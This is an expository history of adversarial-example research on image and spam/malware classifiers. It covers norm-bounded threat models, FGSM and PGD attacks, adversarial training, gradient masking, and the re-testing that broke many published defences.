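# How proxy evaluations and benchmark overfitting shaped research on defences against adversarial examples

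## 2004–2017: Adversarial examples and how small perturbations became the standard problem

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known ones are photographs. An image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list, may label a photograph correctly but label an altered copy "ostrich", even though a person cannot tell the two apart. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness.

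Researchers have worked on defences since 2004, and at a growing pace. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the preceding two years. Researchers can't test a defence on every input an attacker might send, so they take images from a public dataset, let a known attack program change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, and count how many images the classifier still gets right. This count is a proxy for security against real attackers. Benchmark overfitting occurs when a defence raises the count without improving that security.

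This proxy has two origins, computer security and the study of neural networks, and researchers in the two fields wanted different things from it.

### Images, attackers and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A digit from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so its list has 784 numbers. The list for a colour picture from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. A neural network takes this list, x, and uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, to assign a probability to each label. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures the error and rises as the probability of the correct label, y, falls. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. Training takes many thousands of these steps.

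An attacker can use the same method to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, holding θ fixed. This gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Most of the attacks in this history work by following it.

How far the attacker may follow it depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. For example, a burglar trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs to be mistaken for someone authorised to enter. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including θ, and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

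For images, the rule about what the attacker may do usually takes the form of a size limit. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixels, so that the attacked image is x + δ. An l_p norm is a way of measuring the size of such a list:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance. With p = 1, it is the sum of all the changes. As p grows without limit, it becomes the largest change to any single pixel, called the l_infinity norm. The limit on the norm is the budget, written ε (epsilon). Under l_infinity with ε = 8/255, all pixels may change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. The set of images within the budget is the norm ball around x. The choice of norm affects how an attack looks. Biggio and Roli describe l_2 and l_infinity attacks as a faint alteration across the whole image, and l_1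 attacks as scattered, strongly altered pixels that resemble salt and pepper.

The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to find a small perturbation of each image that causes an error. The attacker can miss perturbations that exist, so the measured robust accuracy can be too high.

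### Spam, malware and the price of a change

Security research on the problem did not involve images at first. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with gains and losses. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up how strongly each word in a message counts for or against spam. In the simplest version, the spammer loses 1 unit for every word added and gains 20 for every spam message that gets through. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter designed to counter the spammer's best move missed 93, but it was given the spammer's exact gains and losses, and the spammer expected an ordinary filter.

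The spammer in this game stops at twenty words because a twenty-first would cost more than the message earns, regardless of whether a reader would notice it. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) used a similar measure. It assigned each feature of a message a cost per unit of change and summed these costs over all features, which gives a weighted l_1 distance from the message the spammer would have liked to send. Distances were therefore part of the field from the start, but they represented the attacker's expense. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems and of defences, which later threat models built on.

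All this early work attacked simple, mostly linear classifiers, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be more robust. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and reported that the most aggressive evasion they could conceive had succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue instead that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was very weak evidence of robustness to attacks designed for the nonlinear detector. Šrndić and Laskov later used a stronger attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

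That stronger attack came from a paper both had co-authored, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013). The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and lowers the classifier's maliciousness score g(x) by gradient descent, subject to a limit on the distance from x⁰. If a step exceeds the limit, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. Biggio and colleagues wrote that the distance is specific to the application and should reflect the attacker's effort. For PDF files they counted keywords and let the attacker add them but not remove them, because removing an object tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier.

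Neural networks at first looked much more robust in these experiments because the attack stalled after a few steps. Far from the boundary between the two classes, the network's score was nearly flat, so the gradient that guided the attack was close to zero. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that made the file more like legitimate files. This gave the search a usable gradient, and many more files evaded the network. Researchers now use the term gradient masking for cases where a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attack find them.

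In an MNIST experiment in the same paper, the attack alters a "3" until the classifier labels it "7". Biggio and colleagues called this a toy example and included it to show readers what the algorithm does. The PDF files were the realistic case, but most research in the following years used digits and small photographs.

### A puzzle about neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had no attacker in mind. They wanted to know what image networks had learned. One way to find out, as Biggio and Roli retell it, was to look for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, in the expectation that the change would be something meaningful, a new background perhaps or a different shape. For an image x and a wrong label l they posed this problem:

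minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r within the valid range

Here f is the classifier and r is the change. They could solve this only approximately, but for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard or impossible to see. On MNIST, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about fifteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly. Images altered to defeat one model also caused errors in others, at rates ranging from 2% to 87% among six MNIST models.

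Szegedy and colleagues named these images "adversarial examples". The discovery was surprising because the changes were so small; nobody would have been surprised that a large change could alter the answer. But smallness is an odd requirement for security. Biggio and Roli call the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed the main misconception in the field. An attacker will use the largest perturbation available to get a confident error, so a tester should plot accuracy against increasing perturbation size instead of looking for the smallest change that causes an error.

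A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much cheaper attack. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. The l_infinity norm of the change stays at ε however large n is, while the effect grows in proportion to n. With 3,072 numbers, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the sum moves by almost 10, although no single pixel has changed much. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen, and derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

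δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method takes one gradient computation per image. With a perturbation size of ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

The linearity explanation for adversarial examples has held up less well than FGSM itself. If it were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that they lie in different regions, and that the network is markedly more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. By then, FGSM had already come into wide use, along with the l_infinity ball.

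Because FGSM takes little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could also use it during training. This was an early form of adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs that an attack has altered. They gave equal weight to the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images, which they recomputed as the network changed. The resulting network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, with an error rate of 86.2%.

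### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The version that became standard is the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They complained that earlier defences came without any clear statement of what they protected against, and proposed to begin with the statement. Fix a set of allowed perturbations, and ask for parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst of them:

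min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimisation is training. If the whole expression is close to zero, no perturbation in the set can do much harm, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size α:

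xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection back into the allowed set. Under l_infinity, this means that any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the limit. For example, suppose a pixel has the value 100, ε is 8 and the step size is 2. PGD starts from a random point in the ball, where the pixel's value might be 103. If the gradient keeps pointing towards brighter values, the pixel goes to 105, 107 and then 108 instead of 109, and stays there unless the gradient changes sign. All the other pixels move at the same time, and after each step the algorithm computes a new gradient from the new image. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point and relies on it being a good guide to the entire ball.

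Adversarial training with PGD alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions, following the gradient computed at the worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. Mądry and colleagues still observed that the loss on attacked images fell steadily through training.

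Their argument for trusting PGD was empirical. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and therefore that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much worse perturbations might exist where gradient methods would rarely find them.

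On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, their network labelled 98.8% of digits correctly without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on those images. Robustness also required larger networks; the smallest ones, when trained against PGD, assigned every image to the same class. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory" but concluded that secure networks were within reach, and they published their models and invited others to attack them.

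The paper gave little space to choosing the set of allowed perturbations. It said the set should capture perceptual similarity, and it described the l_infinity ball as a natural notion that others had already studied. It left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

### What a failed attack leaves open

When an attack fails on an image, either no image within the perturbation budget makes the classifier err, or one exists and the attack missed it. The failure doesn't show which, whereas a success proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. Accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and adding further attacks can lower that bound but never raise it.

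The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD (the attack it had trained against), and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and the limit on perturbation size were the same each time, and only the effort of the search changed. A reader who saw only the FGSM figure would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

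Mądry and colleagues also point to a more embarrassing case, a 2015 paper by Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn all pictures into the same uniform grey rectangle. No classifier could then tell them apart, so the true robust accuracy could not have been anywhere near 70%.

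Computing the exact figure would be better, but this is NP-hard in general, which means that a method that could do it quickly in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This is true even for some simple classifiers. Dalvi and colleagues proved that finding the successful attack that takes the least effort against a naive Bayes filter is NP-hard, because it contains the knapsack problem. The attacker has many possible changes, each with its own effort and effect, and must reach a required total effect with the least total effort. Their problem, at least, had a fast approximate solution.

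Finding the worst perturbation is hard for modern networks because there are so many cases to check. A common kind of network consists of units that are either off or pass their input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and the worst perturbation is easy to find. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, and different points in the ball can produce different patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and exact answers are sometimes feasible for small networks. Certified defences instead prove, for a given input, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. True robust accuracy lies between this bound and the accuracy measured under the best attack so far.

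### Labels borrowed from nearby points

In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues justified restricting perturbations to a norm ball by the limited precision of digital images. These often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. This argument supports only a tiny budget, and the ε of 0.25 they used on MNIST is more than sixty times coarser. They justified that value in a footnote by a different criterion, that the correct answer stays the same: the digits are essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read them after the perturbation.

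*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a summary of a lecture given that year, made this the main argument. Scoring a classifier on an attacker's image requires the correct label. For objects in photographs, only people can supply that label authoritatively, and having them label every attacked image would be slow and expensive. But if the attacked image is close enough to a test image with a known label, it can be given the same label, and the evaluation needs no human labellers. The 2014 paper hints at this idea when it likens adversarial training to learning with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points", though that remark is about training.

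Goodfellow wanted ε to be as large as possible without altering the true class, whether or not the change was visible, so that the classifier could be tested on as wide a range of images as possible while reusing the original images' labels. He preferred l_infinity for the same reason. In his MNIST example, the closest pair of digits from different classes by l_2 distance, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a 4 perfectly recognisable, has an l_2 size of 4.8. An l_2 budget large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a 4 to be changed into a 9, making the reused label wrong. Under l_infinity the noise measures 0.3, less than the 0.76 between the closest pair from different classes. (He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.) He added that this argument applies to object recognition, and that for malware the natural test would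 use changes to the code that preserve what the program does.

Goodfellow called the norm-ball problem a "toy game" and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists use for much of their basic research. The problem was clear and difficult, but it did not model any real attack. He had hoped that something simple, perhaps Bayesian neural networks, would solve it and also do well on images that nobody could score automatically.

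By 2018 the same ball had several justifications. Mądry and colleagues used it as a rough account of what looks alike to a person and spoke of a security guarantee. Goodfellow used it to get labels without extra labelling work. The difference matters because a robust accuracy of 45.8% means something quite different as a measure of protection than as a score in a laboratory exercise. Many papers on defences presented robust accuracy as a measure of protection, and critics soon objected that these papers had not identified any attacker whose abilities the ball describes.

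### Three gaps

A robust accuracy on a benchmark can mislead in at least three separate ways.

The attack-strength gap is the difference between robust accuracy under the attacks the researchers used and under the worst attack the threat model allows. The threat-model gap is the difference between robustness under the tested threat model and robustness to what real attackers can do. The dataset gap is the difference between results on benchmark data such as CIFAR-10 and results on the tasks that matter.

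A hypothetical classifier labels 930 of 1,000 test images correctly when it is not under attack. A weak attack within the perturbation budget reduces that number to 700, and a strong attack within the same budget reduces it to 450. Small rotations, chosen to cause as many errors as possible, reduce it to 100.

A paper that reports only the weak attack will give a robust accuracy of 70%. The true figure for this budget is at most 45%, so the attack-strength gap is at least 25 percentage points. It may be larger, since a stronger attack might leave only 400 of the 1,000 images correctly classified. Rotating an image by a few degrees shifts its edges across the pixel grid and changes many pixels by far more than ε, so the rotated image lies outside the ball even though any person would give it the same label. If real attackers can rotate images, robustness to what they can do is at most 10%.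 The threat-model gap is then about 35 points, which is an estimate because 45% and 10% are both upper bounds. Even if researchers found the perfect attack for the ball and it left exactly 450 images correctly classified, using it would close only the attack-strength gap, and the classifier would still fail on 900 of the 1,000 rotated images.

None of the four numbers measures the dataset gap. To measure it, researchers would have to collect new images from the place where the classifier will be used. Goodfellow observed that datasets tend to consist of clean, typical views of their subjects, while people with phones take unusual pictures. His example was a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material".

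These gaps can widen as a field works on its benchmark. Under Goodhart's law, a metric stops being useful when people use it as a target. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe adversarial robustness itself as an instance, because a classifier's output is a good indicator of what a picture shows only until an attacker optimises that output. Designers of defences can likewise optimise robust accuracy. If they keep every change that raises it under one fixed attack, some of those changes will merely obstruct that attack, as a number of published defences turned out to do.

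Mądry and colleagues saw this inside a single training run. Networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget learned to handle those images but had no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD removed that problem but fitted the networks to the budget instead. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, the value used in training.

Optimising a proxy does no harm if whatever raises the proxy also raises the thing it stands for, and Goodfellow's hope for the toy game depended on this. By June 2018 he found the results so far disappointing. The best had come from methods that optimise the performance measure directly, including certified defences, but these results did not hold outside the ball. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had withstood months of public attacks under the l_infinity rule, but an attacker who measured changes by l_1 could break it.

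## 2016–2024: Defences that withstood only the attacks they were tested against

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers re-tested more than thirty published defences with stronger attacks, and most of the reported robustness disappeared. The re-tests usually kept the threat model that the defence's designers had chosen. In those cases, the drops came from stronger attacks rather than looser limits on the attacker.

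### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress neural networks. A large network labels each training image with probabilities, say 80% for "7" and 20% for "1", and a smaller network learns from these soft labels. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) applied the procedure to two networks of equal size and kept the second. They wanted a network with small gradients, because an attack needs a slight change in the pixels to cause a big change in the output.

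The procedure depends on a setting known as the temperature, T. A network first computes a raw score for each class, its logit z, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Ordinary networks use a temperature of T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Papernot and colleagues trained both networks at a high temperature and then ran the second one at T = 1. An attack that alters a few pixels at a time succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary MNIST network and 0.45% against the distilled one. On CIFAR-10 its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

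The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the few-pixel attack had failed. A network that has its logits divided by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger, and at T = 1 they are no longer divided. The logits of their distilled network had an average total size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

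Suppose a classifier gives two classes logits of 5 and 0. The second class has a probability of about 0.7%, and a small change to the image will change that noticeably. If the logits are 500 and 0, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is also zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. But multiplying all logits by 100 never changes which one is largest, so the same adversarial examples still fool the classifier.

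Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against the distilled network, changing about 36 pixels per digit. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed about 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack for the distilled network, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives no sign that distillation protected the network.

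A more general attack followed in August. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, posed the attacker's problem as:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of (zᵢ − z_t), −κ )

Here t is the label the attacker wants. The difference zᵢ − z_t is how far the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the logit for t, and it falls below zero once the network classifies the image as t. The constant κ sets how far below zero the attack should push this difference, and c balances the two goals. Because f compares logits directly, the softmax function cannot flatten its gradient. Carlini and Wagner's attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried on distilled networks. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 100, the old attack succeeded less and less often, but the distance to the new attack's adversarial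 examples had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that defensive distillation adds almost no value. Attacks had to change images somewhat more, with the average l_2 distance rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but distillation did not stop any of them. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with the confidence parameter κ set to 40 and sent the resulting images to the distilled network, which misclassified practically all of them. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed against distillation when they divided the logits by the temperature T.

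### Ten detectors

Several groups then tried to recognise adversarial examples and reject them, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three attackers. One did not know a detector was in place, another knew its type but not its parameters, and the third knew everything about it. This last attacker can mount an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence with knowledge of how it works.

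All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew about them. Even against an attacker unaware of them, six did much worse than their designers had reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

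Another design gave an MNIST classifier an eleventh class, "adversarial", and trained it on attacked digits. It caught 98.5% of the images from the unaware attacker. The informed attacker treated the eleventh class as one more label to avoid and succeeded every time. The average distance from the original digit rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

Some of the detectors relied on properties of the dataset. One checked for unusual activity in pixel patterns that hardly vary between images, and on MNIST this separated attacked digits from clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the image border, which is almost always black in MNIST but turns faintly grey after an attack. On CIFAR-10 they found no detectable difference between attacked and clean images. A second detector compared the network's internal representation of an image with those of training images that had the same label.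 On CIFAR-10, it scored 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than the original photographs.

Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, the one that held up best runs an image through the network 30 times, each time with different units switched off at random, and rejects it if the answers vary too much. Their first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a fairly good defence. Carlini and Wagner instead investigated why the attack had failed. Their objective contained probabilities that varied over several orders of magnitude, so no value of the attack's weighting constant could balance it. They replaced it with the average of the ordinary attack objective over several fixed versions of the network, and 98% of attacks succeeded. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about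 five times larger than without the detector, but were still invisible. They considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken.

### How gradients mislead an attacker

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. Because they included every paper of this kind instead of picking out suspicious ones, seven out of nine is a fair estimate of how common gradient masking was among such defences at that conference.

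"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" uses the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence, and distinguishes three causes: steps with no usable derivative, randomness, and very long computations. A single pixel can illustrate the first cause. Let its value be 100 and ε be 8, so the attacker may choose any value from 92 to 108. The defence rounds the value to the nearest ten, and the classifier's score for the correct label is 107 minus the rounded value. The classifier is correct as long as this score is positive.

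When the pixel is at 100, the score is 7. Moving the pixel slightly leaves the rounded value at 100, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there never moves. At 106, the rounded value is 110 and the score is −3, which is an error. To reach it, the attacker computes the score with the real rounding but computes the gradient as if rounding did nothing. Brightening the pixel then appears to lower the score, so the attack moves in steps of 2 from 100 to 102, 104 and 106. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

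A gradient can also point the wrong way. Let u be the change to the pixel and let the score be

3 − u/2 + ½ sin(4u)

The last term is a ripple that never changes the score by more than half a point, but it makes the slope +1.5 at u = 0, so darkening the pixel seems to lower the score. The fast gradient sign method therefore moves to u = −8, where the score is 6.7. At u = +8 the score would have been −0.7, and the classifier would have made an error. Projected gradient descent with steps of 2 moves to −2, where the slope has the opposite sign, then returns to 0 and repeats this forever. An attacker who ignores the gradient and compares the scores at −4 and +4 gets 5.1 and 0.9, and picks the right direction.

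Two of the ICLR defences worked much like the rounding example. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros; with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone in the same comparison. The other defence altered images before classification, such as by compressing them or rebuilding them from patches of clean images. Its strongest versions had kept over 60% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. BPDA combined with averaging over the defence's randomness reduced this to 0%.

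Randomness in a defence misleads an attacker because each gradient is correct for only one random draw. One defence resized every image by a random amount and added a border of random width. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a search over many more draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over sampled draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Another defence switched off units at random, and its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step broke it.

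The third cause is a long chain of computations, in which gradients become too small or too large to use. PixelDefend uses a generative model, which has learned what typical images look like, to rebuild a suspicious picture before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought it too difficult to compute gradients through the whole process. BPDA skipped the rebuilding step when passing gradients backwards, and reduced accuracy to 9%. The attack was only partly successful against Defense-GAN, a similar defence for MNIST, where it worked on 45% of images.

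Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training retained 47% accuracy under attack, no lower than the 45.8% they had reported. A variant with a reported accuracy of 16% at a smaller perturbation budget retained 15%. Both teams had used strong iterative attacks in their own evaluations.

### When a stronger attacker seems to do worse

An attacker with more knowledge or a larger budget can do anything a weaker one can, so robust accuracy should never be higher against the stronger attacker. When a paper reports that it is, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, the stronger attacker's search must have failed, for example by getting stuck.

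Before anyone broke thermometer encoding, an attack with no access to the defended network had already proved more effective than a white-box attack. The defence's designers reported 80% accuracy under the white-box attack, but images made to defeat a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. Likewise, in the rounding example above, an attacker who picks whole pixel values at random finds an error about one time in four, while the attack that follows the gradient from 100 never finds one.

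Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of obfuscated gradients. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The success rate may not rise when the attacker is allowed to change the image more. It may also stay below 100% when the size of the change is unlimited, even though the attacker could then replace the image with a different one.

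These symptoms can expose a bad evaluation, but a bad evaluation may also show none of them. If the weak and strong attacks both fail, the figures will look orderly. Gilmer and colleagues therefore treat hardness inversion as a sanity check and doubt that such heuristics will be enough.

### A checklist, and thirteen more defences

In February 2019 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, some of whom had broken defences and some of whom had built them, published advice on testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They included a checklist for avoiding common flaws, which recommends, among other things, measuring accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets and running attacks with enough steps and restarts. They also warned against testing a defence only on images made to fool the undefended classifier. They called the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warned that following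 them blindly would probably do harm, since each had to be thought through for the defence in question.

A year later Carlini expected to find that defences had improved, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined. By their count, the share of papers with an adaptive attack had nevertheless risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Only three of the thirteen papers lacked one, according to Carlini (2020) in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*.

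The table gives one result for each defence. Percentages are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε of about 8/255 unless it says otherwise.

| Defence | Idea | Original evaluation | Re-test by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Keep only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0% with adversarial training | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Reject images whose logits shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected |
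| Generative classifiers | Classify with a model of how images arise | Above 0% even at ε = 25/255 | 0% |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Compress the image first | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | A median of 14.8 changed pixels suffices |
| Rethinking softmax cross entropy | Train with a different loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% |
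| Ensemble diversity | Train networks to differ in their wrong answers | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | 0% |
| EMPIR | Let networks of different numerical precision vote | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Compare the transcript of part of a recording with the whole | Some attacks failed even without a size limit | All succeed, with a median change of 46 units against 41 undefended |
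| Mixup inference | Blend the image with others and average the answers | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Delete random pixels and reconstruct them | 50% with adversarial training | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train one robust detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Reject images that are unstable under noise or hard to attack further | Attacks succeeded on 8.5% or 32% at ε = 0.1, depending on the loss | 0%, none detected |

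Some of these evaluations had flaws that the checklist was meant to catch. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble used only ten steps of projected gradient descent. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then added an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, and after some repetition accuracy fell to zero.

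Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami found that their defence, which used error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn any picture uniformly grey. Accuracy fell as the budget grew, which they took as evidence against gradient masking, but it should have fallen to zero. Their implementation applied logarithms to very small numbers in a way that destroyed the gradient, and removing those operations was the main step in breaking the defence.

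Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks. The defence was simple, its gradients appeared usable for attacks, and its designers had written an adaptive attack for it. In one version, each class has a detector, and the classifier chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct detector scores 4 and the best wrong one scores 1, an attack that adds 5 to both improves its objective from 1 to 6, but the label stays the same because the correct detector now scores 9. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong label in turn, raising its detector's score relative to the others, which reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

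The checklist was not enough in this case because extra steps and restarts can show that a search has converged, but a converged search for the wrong quantity still misses adversarial examples. Copying an adaptive attack from an earlier paper has a similar weakness. The ME-Net paper used BPDA, which had broken comparable defences, but did not average over the random pixel deletions at each step. When the attack averaged over 40 random masks, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The same type of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net had reduced robustness, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack.

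Carlini's summary was that the defences failed in the same way as before, by making gradient descent difficult, although their designers argued at length that this was not happening. The detailed re-tests show more varied causes. Asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, failed because of its objective and not because of masked gradients. The thirteen defences also can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole field, since Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas, though before they knew the results. A little of the robustness was real. ME-Net's classifier kept about 10% accuracy against their attacks without its preprocessing step, which is remarkable for a network that had never trained on adversarial examples.

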